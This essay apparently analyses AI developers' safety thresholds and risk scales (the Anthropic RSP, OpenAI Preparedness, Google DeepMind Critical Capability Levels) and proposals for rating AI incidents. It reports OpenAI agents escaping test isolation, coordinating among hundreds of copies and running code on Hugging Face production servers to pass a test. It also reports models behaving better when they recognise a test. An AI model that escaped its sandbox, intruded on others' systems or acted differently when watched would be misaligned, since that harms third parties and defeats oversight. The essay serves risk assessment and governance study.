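In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below, explaining that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A model can be excellent at biology and mediocre at research, so a single scale for both would obscure its ability in one of them.

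### ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not determined that the model could help a novice build a weapon. But under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it.

That rule rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it makes the level ambiguous. ASL-3 could mean that a model was dangerous or that Anthropic could no longer prove it was safe. Biosafety level 4 is ambiguous in the same way.

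The standard had changed eight days earlier. Version 2.2 took sophisticated insiders off the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the main danger at CBRN-3 was large numbers of people getting round the safeguards, rather than a few employees stealing the weights. This is a reasonable argument, but "ASL-3" referred to a different standard in June than it had in April.

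The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. In the post that introduced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) says the policy forced it to build them. This is probably the best evidence that a numbered level has changed an AI company's behaviour, although it comes from the company itself.

### Why Anthropic stopped building the ladder

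Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, models had come close to thresholds without clearly crossing them, so the case for others to act was weak. Second, the political climate in the United States had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards at higher levels. RAND, a research organisation, had described the strictest of its five security levels, SL5, as "currently not possible" in a report.

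Anthropic split its policy into one part for its own plans and another for industry-wide recommendations, which it says it can't commit to following alone. It could instead have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that were easy to meet, but said that this would undermine the policy's intent.

Under the recommendations, a developer should give a "strong argument" that its models won't make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. For models that could help a novice build a known weapon, the argument has to cover individuals and small teams. For models that automate research, the people it has to cover include state-backed teams and the developer's own chief executive.

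Outsiders can't simply check an argument against a list, which is also a drawback of WHO's switch from fixed biosafety levels to risk assessment. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

### The pause commitment

The 2023 policy had also implied that Anthropic would stop training or releasing models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 removed this language. Their first reaction was rather negative, and they still think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release models with unacceptable risks.

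They give two reasons why less was lost than it seems. First, the old commitment had an escape clause in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but from the second version Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent measures. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

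Raters have an incentive to give lower ratings on any scale where a high rating creates obligations for them. If hurricane forecasters had to pay for evacuations, we would expect fewer category 5 forecasts. Removing the obligations makes honest ratings more likely, but it also removes much of the reason for having a rating.

Williams and Freund came to a more positive view, mainly because version 3.0 introduced regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, but they worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying, listed the end of unilateral commitments to slow or stop development among his complaints, in an exchange described by thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

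Anthropic still commits to delay under two conditions. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument for safety. It will also delay if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse. Both conditions require Anthropic to know what rivals are doing in private, so they may seldom be met.

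### What remains of the levels

The levels remain in a short appendix to version 3.4. Anthropic still uses "ASL" to describe the safeguards on its existing models, but it no longer uses the levels to define what future models will need, because it found a specific list of controls "overly rigid".

ASL-3 is therefore still in force, and Anthropic promises safeguards at least that strong for any model that can help a novice build a chemical or biological weapon. But there is no ASL-4 for a model to reach, so the scale is in a sense saturated. Anthropic has released several generations of stronger models since Claude Opus 4, but the highest level it has defined in detail is still ASL-3, which it activated in 2025.

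A different set of ranked labels has partly taken its place. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned models would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". The new rating appeared in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports tests of that model. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is organised as a chain of claims, many of which describe something as "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Readers of climate reports misjudged such phrases even when they could look up the definitions.

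### The four current thresholds

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. Anthropic's newest model in November 2026 was Claude Mythos 5.2. The last column gives the latest published judgement on each threshold.

| Threshold | Ability | Anthropic's own plan | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use one | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | Reached, in the Mythos 5.1 card |
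| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare experts needed to develop one | Similar safeguards for more uses, advice to governments | Not reached by Mythos 5.2 |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly able to carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Publish the evidence and the level of risk | Risk "low" for Mythos 5.2 |
| Automated research | Replace Anthropic's researchers, or double the pace of AI progress | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, tests of alignment and safeguards | Not reached by Mythos 5.2, but met on the company's expectations |

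Radiological and nuclear weapons are no longer on the list, and neither are cyberattacks, which Anthropic had kept under "ongoing assessment" in version 2.2. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals in the policy and suggest that Anthropic may now consider these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

### CB-1 and CB-2

CB-1 concerns how many people could build a weapon. A student with an undergraduate science degree could follow good instructions for a known agent, so a model that supplies those instructions adds many potential attackers. For CB-2, Anthropic imagines a much smaller and more ambitious group, a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs that would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace that specialist from design through to dispersal.

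Anthropic has changed the second threshold substantially. In 2025 it covered help for a state programme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) changed this to significant help with weapons that could do damage "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19". Since May 2026 the damage only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model has to replace the expert rather than just provide significant help. The lower damage requirement makes the threshold easier to reach, while the need to replace the expert makes it harder, so a judgement of "not reached" from March 2026 can't be compared directly with one from November.

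Anthropic tests for CB-2 partly by giving teams a hard scientific task and access to the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results for Mythos 5.2. One of the tasks involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often wrongly described small variations on existing work as new ideas.

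Mowshowitz agreed that this fell short of CB-2 but objected that nobody had said what result would have been enough. A result of 15 on this measure doesn't correspond to any point on the threshold, whereas anyone who knows an asteroid's impact energy and probability can calculate its Torino level.

Anthropic separates capability from safeguards by selling the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, an older and weaker model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Because the underlying abilities are the same, a threshold rating applies equally to both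 products, and a customer can't use it to judge which one is safer to offer the public.

### A threshold met in advance

The threshold for automated research is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the pace of progress here means making two years of normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold improvement. At double the pace, they would improve 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in a year. This is different from each researcher getting twice as much done, which may produce less than twice the progress.

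Under version 3.4, the threshold is not met if AI does much of the research but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement, so a company could be below it even if AI systems did most of its research.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the Mythos 5.2 system card, dated one day earlier, in which Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold. Both statements can be true because the card is about one model, while the filing rests on "what we expect from future models" and the company's overall rate of progress.

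METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although it agreed that the catastrophic risks from them were low. Zinner reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by 15 July, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

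Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, so the disagreement is partly about which side of a line the same evidence falls on. Similarly, the computing centres' nearly identical estimates for 2024 YR4 gave levels 0 and 1. A forecast is a reasonable basis for a warning, because by the time a trend is visible in released models, the research behind it is already over. But METR could at least examine past data, while Anthropic has not published the forecasts behind its decision.

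The immediate consequences are modest. The policy lists plans for this threshold, such as keeping central logs of critical AI development and having AI search them for threats from staff or AI systems, but it doesn't require a pause. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications", and co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised a few days earlier to publish an analysis of where the company stood in relation to its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

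Anthropic announced all this less than nine months after version 3.0 had made such an announcement much less burdensome. Under version 2.2, dramatic acceleration would have required at least ASL-4 security. The timing fits the claim that the old policy discouraged candour, but progress also sped up during those months, and that may fully explain the announcement.

### OpenAI's four levels, then two

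OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, rated each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and the model's ability to act on its own. The overall rating was the highest of the four, as in INES.

OpenAI rated each model's risk before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the second rating was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that rating was high or lower. The second rating measured the remaining risk, so better safeguards could lower it. The US terror alert also measured remaining risk, but it gave a single colour, with no separate rating for the risk before safeguards.

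In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the levels to High and Critical and stopped combining the areas into one overall level. The levels now describe capability, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. It dropped persuasion from the areas it tracks and kept biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General meaning | Could make existing routes to severe harm easier | Could open up new routes to severe harm |
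| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities | Develops working attacks on many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a general goal |
| Requirement | Sufficient safeguards before release | Safeguards during development as well |

Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Removing the "low" and "medium" levels sacrificed little, because neither had restricted anything.

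At the time, OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt development of such a model until it had done so.

### Astra at Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, for biology, when it released ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic with ASL-3, it did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. The first model it treated as High in cybersecurity was GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

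GPT-6 Astra reached a higher level within seven months. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI couldn't rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity for the unreleased model, and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating in a post called *Path to Astra*. Astra was the company's first model at that level.

OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later, first to a limited set of organisations, and planned to extend it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks. According to Axios, only a small group of testers would get access to Astra's full cyber abilities.

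The rating changed who could use which abilities and slowed the work for a few weeks, but it did not keep the model off the market. That might surprise someone who remembered the 2023 framework, which barred further development of any model that was still critical after safeguards. "Critical" now describes what Astra could do with its safeguards off, and most customers will only use it with them on.

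### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. It defines Critical Capability Levels, abilities at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. Each risk area has its own levels, and most areas have only one or two, so the levels don't form a single scale.

The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research, and models that might use their reasoning to evade human control. For several of its capability levels, the framework recommends a level of security for the model's weights.

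Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so that it has time to prepare. This is useful, and the other two schemes do it only informally. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. Google DeepMind uses "critical" for the first level at which it worries about a model, whereas OpenAI uses it for the second.

### One model under three schemes

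No developer rates another company's model, so there is no official set of three ratings to compare. The table applies the other two companies' 2025 wording to what is publicly known about Claude Mythos 5.2. Only the first column contains official judgements, and its biology entry combines the cards for Mythos 5.1 and 5.2.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI's wording | Google DeepMind's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
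| Biology | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Probably High | Probably at the first level for CBRN weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Probably High, Critical unclear | Probably at the level for cyberattacks |
| AI research | Not reached by this model | Probably High, not Critical | Depends on what counts as "substantially" faster progress |

The two developers' thresholds are easiest to match in biology, because Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High both describe help for someone with basic technical training. But Anthropic's higher threshold concerns whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, while OpenAI's Critical threshold also covers a model that could make a dangerous biological agent by operating laboratory equipment on its own.

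Anthropic's policy assigns no level to cybersecurity, even though its models are clearly capable in that area. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published vulnerabilities. This doesn't settle whether OpenAI would rate it Critical, because finding known flaws is different from attacking well-defended systems unaided. Fable still blocks attempts to generate attacks, so Anthropic has strong safeguards despite assigning no level. A reader who compared only the ratings would conclude that Astra is dangerous in this area and Mythos is not.

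The companies' thresholds differ most for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model that outperforms human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Google DeepMind has a level for progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but sets no number. If the pace of AI progress tripled at all three companies, Anthropic would be well past its threshold, OpenAI could still be below Critical, and Google DeepMind would have to judge whether the acceleration was substantial.

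The companies also rate different things. Anthropic's judgement of November 2026 covered its overall progress, including models that don't exist yet, while OpenAI's rating of Astra covered only that model. One company's rating therefore can't be converted into the other's, just as an INES level can't be converted into a Torino level.

### The three tests

These schemes do best on the test for action. At all three companies, each threshold specifies that the developer should act and at least the general type of safeguard it should add. ASL-3 led to classifiers, and Critical led to restricted access for Astra. But the steps become vaguer as the danger grows. Anthropic's plan for CB-1 lists specific protections, while its plan for automated research includes "moonshot" security projects with no promised result.

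The levels and thresholds are much less useful to people outside the company. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but concluded in February 2026 that this had mostly not happened. A hospital manager who learns that Astra is rated Critical might reasonably want to check the hospital's defences, but the rating includes no guidance for hospitals.

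Some levels are more informative than others. "CB-1 reached, CB-2 not reached" is quite informative because it separates help with known weapons from help with new ones. "ASL-3" conveyed a lot in May 2025 but conveys little now, since much stronger models have the same label. None of the ratings includes a probability that anyone will be harmed.

AI developers' levels and thresholds do worst on the third test. "Critical" sounds like an emergency in progress but describes an ability behind safeguards. The AI R&D-4 threshold used to require ASL-3 security, so the numbers didn't match. The most recent case is the most confusing. In the same week, a reader could read in one Anthropic document that the threshold for automated research had been met and in another that the company's newest model had not met it.

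## Why AI risk is hard to put on one scale

Each threshold covers one ability of one developer's models, so even a reader who understands every threshold has no rating for the danger from AI as a whole. At least two proposals would provide such a rating, and both borrow from the Torino scale.

### A colour for AI

*Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) proposed a six-colour scale for anything that might wipe out humanity. The actions in the third column come from a classification by two other researchers.

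| Colour | Chance of human extinction in the next 100 years | Matching action | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Under 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |
| Green | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| Yellow | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax | Supervolcanic eruption |
| Orange | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
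| Red | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control, strict regulation | AI |
| Purple | Imminent | Extreme war footing | A larger Cuban missile crisis |

Turchin and Denkenberger rate smaller catastrophes by their chance of leading to extinction. They assume that this chance is at least 1% for an event that kills a billion people and 10% for a collapse of civilisation. They estimate around a 10% chance of a civilisation-ending nuclear war this century, which gives a 1% chance of extinction, rated orange. They also estimate a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. Applying the 1% figure gives a 0.1% chance of extinction, at the upper edge of yellow.

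Turchin and Denkenberger based AI's red rating on the level of prevention they say it requires, not on a calculation like these. In a post about the paper, they explain that this level is known, while the probability of an AI catastrophe is not. This makes the rating circular. The colour is no answer to a minister who asks why AI calls for such drastic measures, because the need for those measures is why AI was rated red.

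They defend this by arguing that the right action hardly depends on the exact probability, so an asteroid with a 5% chance of impact needs nearly the same response as one with a 25% chance. But on their own scale, a 5% chance of an impact that would end humanity is orange and a 25% chance is red, and the matching action changes from a Manhattan Project to rationing and population control.

The total danger from all global catastrophes is also rated red, the same colour as AI alone. The only higher colour is for emergencies.

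### Dorigo's index

In 2023 the physicist Tommaso Dorigo sketched a Torino scale for AI on the blogging site Science 2.0. He listed seven threats, from disrupted stock markets to a hostile superintelligence, and rated each on five bands of likelihood and three of severity. Threats limited to one place or topic get an index from 0 to 4. Those that could disrupt all of society get 4 if their probability is at most 1 in 10,000, rising to 8 if it is between 10% and 50%. Existential threats get 10, or 9 if their probability is below 1 in 10,000.

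On Dorigo's index, job losses from automation, which he considers medium in both likelihood and severity, would score 6 or 7. A superintelligence with a one in a billion chance of killing everyone would score 9, higher than an even chance of major social disruption. Even a very large asteroid can score 0 on the Torino scale if its chance of impact is low enough, but no existential threat can score below 9 on Dorigo's index, so the threats that worry him most all score at or near the top.

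Dorigo calls the assessments of likelihood totally arbitrary and says that nobody should use them to make decisions, such as how to divide resources. He hoped that arguments over the values would lead to a more disciplined discussion, and the list of threats is probably more useful for that than the index.

### No background rate

Several objections apply to any single number for AI risk. The Palermo scale compares a new threat with a background rate, but AI has no such rate because it has never caused a global catastrophe. Experts also have little to base their guesses on. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises a 2022 tournament in which subject experts and people with strong forecasting records disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. Few of them changed their minds, although the organisers paid participants who persuaded others.

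The Torino scale needs only a probability and an energy, not a background rate, and experts can estimate probabilities for AI risks too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the next five years. For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, and they could revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons. The top level, "catastrophic", includes more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. On average, the experts put the probability of catastrophic harm at 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, and at more than 10% for 18 of the 24 risks if nobody took extra precautions.

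Those answers are hard to take literally. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance is lower, but it still seems higher than most experts would give if asked directly. People asked to divide 100 points among five boxes may simply put a few in each. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as beliefs rather than calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line.

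A scale without a background rate is therefore possible, but it would rest on opinion where the Torino scale rests on orbit calculations.

### Ability, inclination and safeguards

An AI system does serious harm only if it is capable of it, a user or the system itself attempts it, and the safeguards fail. One of these conditions can become more likely while another becomes less likely. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that the later Claude Mythos Preview was better aligned than Opus 4.6 but posed new risks because it was more capable.

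In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had no malicious intent and were looking for answers that would help them pass. They would have rated low on hostility but high on ability.

Physicists have a formula for combining an asteroid's mass and speed into its energy, but nobody has one for combining the parts of AI risk. One could try multiplying chances. If there were a 50% chance that a model could carry out a certain attack, a 10% chance that someone would try in a given year, and a 2% chance that the safeguards would fail, the yearly risk would be 0.1%. But this works only if each figure already takes account of the others. A model that can break into another company's systems may also be better at breaking out of its own restrictions,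 so the 2% could be too low for the models that can carry out the attack. The lack of a formula is probably the strongest objection to a single number, and the best response is to publish the parts separately.

### Harms without a common unit

AI might kill people, destroy savings or help a government to suppress its opponents, and rating these harms on a single scale requires deciding how much of one equals how much of another. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths and a $100 billion loss at the same level. Fukushima, at $166 billion, would have been "catastrophic" on their scale by its cost alone. At the $6 million per death that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette used for nuclear accidents, a million deaths would cost $6 trillion, sixty times the $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues suspect that permanent authoritarian rule belongs closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

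When an event causes several kinds of harm, INES raters use the highest level, and so did Saeri's experts. That rule misses harm spread over many categories. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applied a set of reporting criteria to ten incidents, including a wave of sexual deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok. At the wave's peak, users generated about 6,700 images an hour without the consent of the people shown. The incident scored 3 out of 5 in several categories but never 4, and the scale had no way to combine the scores.

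Officials compare different kinds of harm every year when they divide a budget between hospitals and flood defences, so a common unit is possible in principle. But it would reflect somebody's values, and readers with other values would learn little from the level.

### Tests that miss abilities

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for doing all the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

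According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because its automated tests had become too easy to be conclusive. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most sceptical answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 45%. Five people at first chose a different answer, and Anthropic asked them what they had meant. One of the five never answered the question directly.

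METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but said that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a field of science. Anthropic's staff gave estimates from 30% to 700% for how much the model increased their productivity, according to the company's system card as quoted in *The Memo* (2026).

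A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* reports that when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse. This suggests that the ordinary tests were too favourable. However, the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether it is being tested, and it may do that with real users too.

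A scale can work with uncertain measurements if the range of uncertainty is known. Estimates of the energy of the asteroid 2024 YR4 varied elevenfold, but it was at Torino level 3 across the whole range. Tests of an AI model, however, give a lower limit on its abilities but no upper limit, because failing a test shows only that the model failed that test.

Anthropic partly avoided the problem in February. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as crossing the threshold would have required, without conceding that the model had crossed it.

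### A moving target

People who want to misuse an AI model look for ways around its safeguards, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course in response to its rating. In 2024 Anthropic was already planning to update its filters regularly to block newly discovered methods. A rating that takes safeguards into account can be wrong the day after someone finds a new method. Raters can deal with this by giving each rating an issue date and an expiry date, as the US government now does with its terrorism alerts.

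An AI system's performance also depends on its tools. In one test of writing faster code, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with a standard set-up, according to the same secondary summary. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on a web forum, cites a 427-fold speed-up for the same model with an experimental set-up.

Risk also depends on what a model can access. Dubach (2026) points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the Hugging Face intrusion involved tools, permissions and network connections as well as a model. The agents also shared their discoveries on an improvised message board, so testing one agent alone would have revealed little about what hundreds could do together.

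Raters could test each model with the strongest set-up they can build, but this would overstate the danger from most ordinary uses. They could instead rate each combination of model, tools and access, much as a laboratory assesses both the microbe and the procedure. That would be more accurate, but one model would have dozens of ratings.

### Rating incidents instead

Events that have already happened should be easier to rate, since nobody has to forecast them. *Name it to tame it*, an article by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes an "AI hazard", which could have caused harm, from an "AI incident", which has caused harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD has also proposed definitions for serious incidents, serious hazards and disasters.

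MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates the events in a public database by the harm they caused. A language model reads the reports and assigns one of five levels in each of 13 categories. MIT says the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the expert survey, has published the thresholds the experts used for ten of these categories. The thresholds for three of them are below.

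| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people |
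| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global loss of privacy |

The steps are very uneven. An accident that killed 200 people and one that killed 900,000 would both be level 4. A loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion.

Most real events are at the low end of the scale. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) applied a severity scale to incidents with self-driving vehicles and found that 96% were negligible or minor and only three were "substantial". Even if these ratings are accurate, a scale of harm can't separate most incidents from one another. INES has the same problem with nuclear events, so it rates near misses by the protections that failed.

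### The Hugging Face intrusion, rated twice

The Hugging Face case shows how much depends on the choice between harm and failed protections.

Nobody was hurt, so the incident is level 1 for physical harm on MIT's thresholds. It is probably also level 1 for privacy. According to Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with the test, and the only customer records they read were technical data about searches. The investigation must have cost well over $10,000. If the cost of the response counts as a direct loss, the financial level is at least 2, and it is 3 if the total passed $1 million, but the companies have not published a figure. A rater who counts only what the agents themselves did would probably choose 1.

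For the second rating, the question is which layers of protection failed.

| Protection | What happened |
|---|---|
| Isolation from the internet | Agents got around it in May, and again in July after repairs |
| Separation between agents | About 1,200 agents exchanged messages |
| OpenAI's monitoring | A team saw early signs in late May, but the decisive alert came on 19 July |
| Hugging Face's security | Agents ran their own code on 41 production servers |
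| Checks on published software | No unauthorised change reached users |

Most of these details come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The number of servers is from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Dubach reports that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

No official scale covers failed protections in AI, but the INES rules for defence in depth can be adapted. Agents had been trying to get around their restrictions since May, so these attempts were an "expected" challenge, and the protection was clearly inadequate. The event would therefore be level 3 for defence in depth, the highest level INES allows on that criterion, but level 0 for harm to people and the environment.

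So the intrusion is either close to nothing or as serious as a near miss can be. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards for the test, but that doesn't make level 3 unfair, because a power station's operator can't excuse missing generators by saying it switched them off itself. Otto reported in CyberScoop that OpenAI later ran an automated review system on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. A working protection was available but not in use.

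People reacted mostly to the failed protections. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and delayed some of its training, and fifteen state attorneys general demanded more details. Schneier on Security said that if the model had been Chinese, the same event would have been an international crisis. Neither rating depends on the developer's nationality, so neither would predict how alarmed governments would be.

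In the weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, the harm rating would hardly have changed, while the rating for failed protections would have kept rising, as Japan's ratings of Fukushima did. On 17 July OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and it only found out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. In late August, METR found that about 700 agents had taken part, rather than the one or two that earlier accounts had suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

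### Narrower scales that could work

The case for an AI scale is stronger than these difficulties suggest. Most of the objections concern a single number for AI as a whole, and other fields don't have such a number either. Astronomers assign a Torino level to one possible impact by one object, not to asteroids in general. A scale can also leave things out and still be useful to people who know what it measures. The Torino scale omits where the object would hit and how much time remains before impact, and hurricane categories omit flooding. An AI scale could pass the three tests without capturing every harm, tool and adversary.

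One candidate is an incident scale with separate ratings for harm and for failed protections. The Hugging Face intrusion would rate low on harm and high on failed protections, which describes it better than an average would. Such a scale would require developers to report near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no standard severity classes for AI incidents and, unlike in older high-risk industries, no widely used system for collecting near-miss reports. Raters would also have to agree on what counts as one event, since the actions of 700 agents could count as one incident or many. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which draws on aviation, nuclear power and biological research, would have developers define incidents in advance and report them promptly to a government agency.

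Some events may not need a level because they should be reported regardless of severity. WHO's regulations, for example, require countries to report even a single mild case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues suggest treating three kinds of AI event the same way: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, and loss of control by the developer. The third would probably have applied to OpenAI's agents regardless of how much damage they did. By contrast, California's law on frontier AI counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

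Common harms do have a background rate. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Gomez and colleagues propose raising the alarm when such a rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. This resembles the Palermo scale's comparison with background risk, but AI companies would first have to measure the same thing. Anthropic publishes figures on "disempowerment potential", which only partly overlaps with OpenAI's category.

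A true hazard rating is also possible for a threat narrow enough to forecast, such as criminals using AI to cause more than $1 billion in damage with a single cyberattack in the next year. Forecasters could estimate the probability of such an attack, say what evidence would change their estimate, and check after a year whether it had happened. The same method would be of little use for human extinction, which is at or near the top of both the colour scale and the index.

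## Who assigns the rating

If OpenAI had rated the Hugging Face intrusion, it would have had an obvious reason to count the harm but not the failed protections. So it matters what a rater gains or loses from the result, whether anyone else has the same data, and whether anyone can overrule the rating.

| Scale | Rater | What a high rating costs the rater | Who else has the data | Who can overrule |
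|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torino | Three orbit-computing centres | Some embarrassment if the threat vanishes | Anyone who downloads the observations | Nobody |
| INES | Country where the event occurred | Damage to its reputation and nuclear industry | Other countries, if material crosses the border | Nobody |
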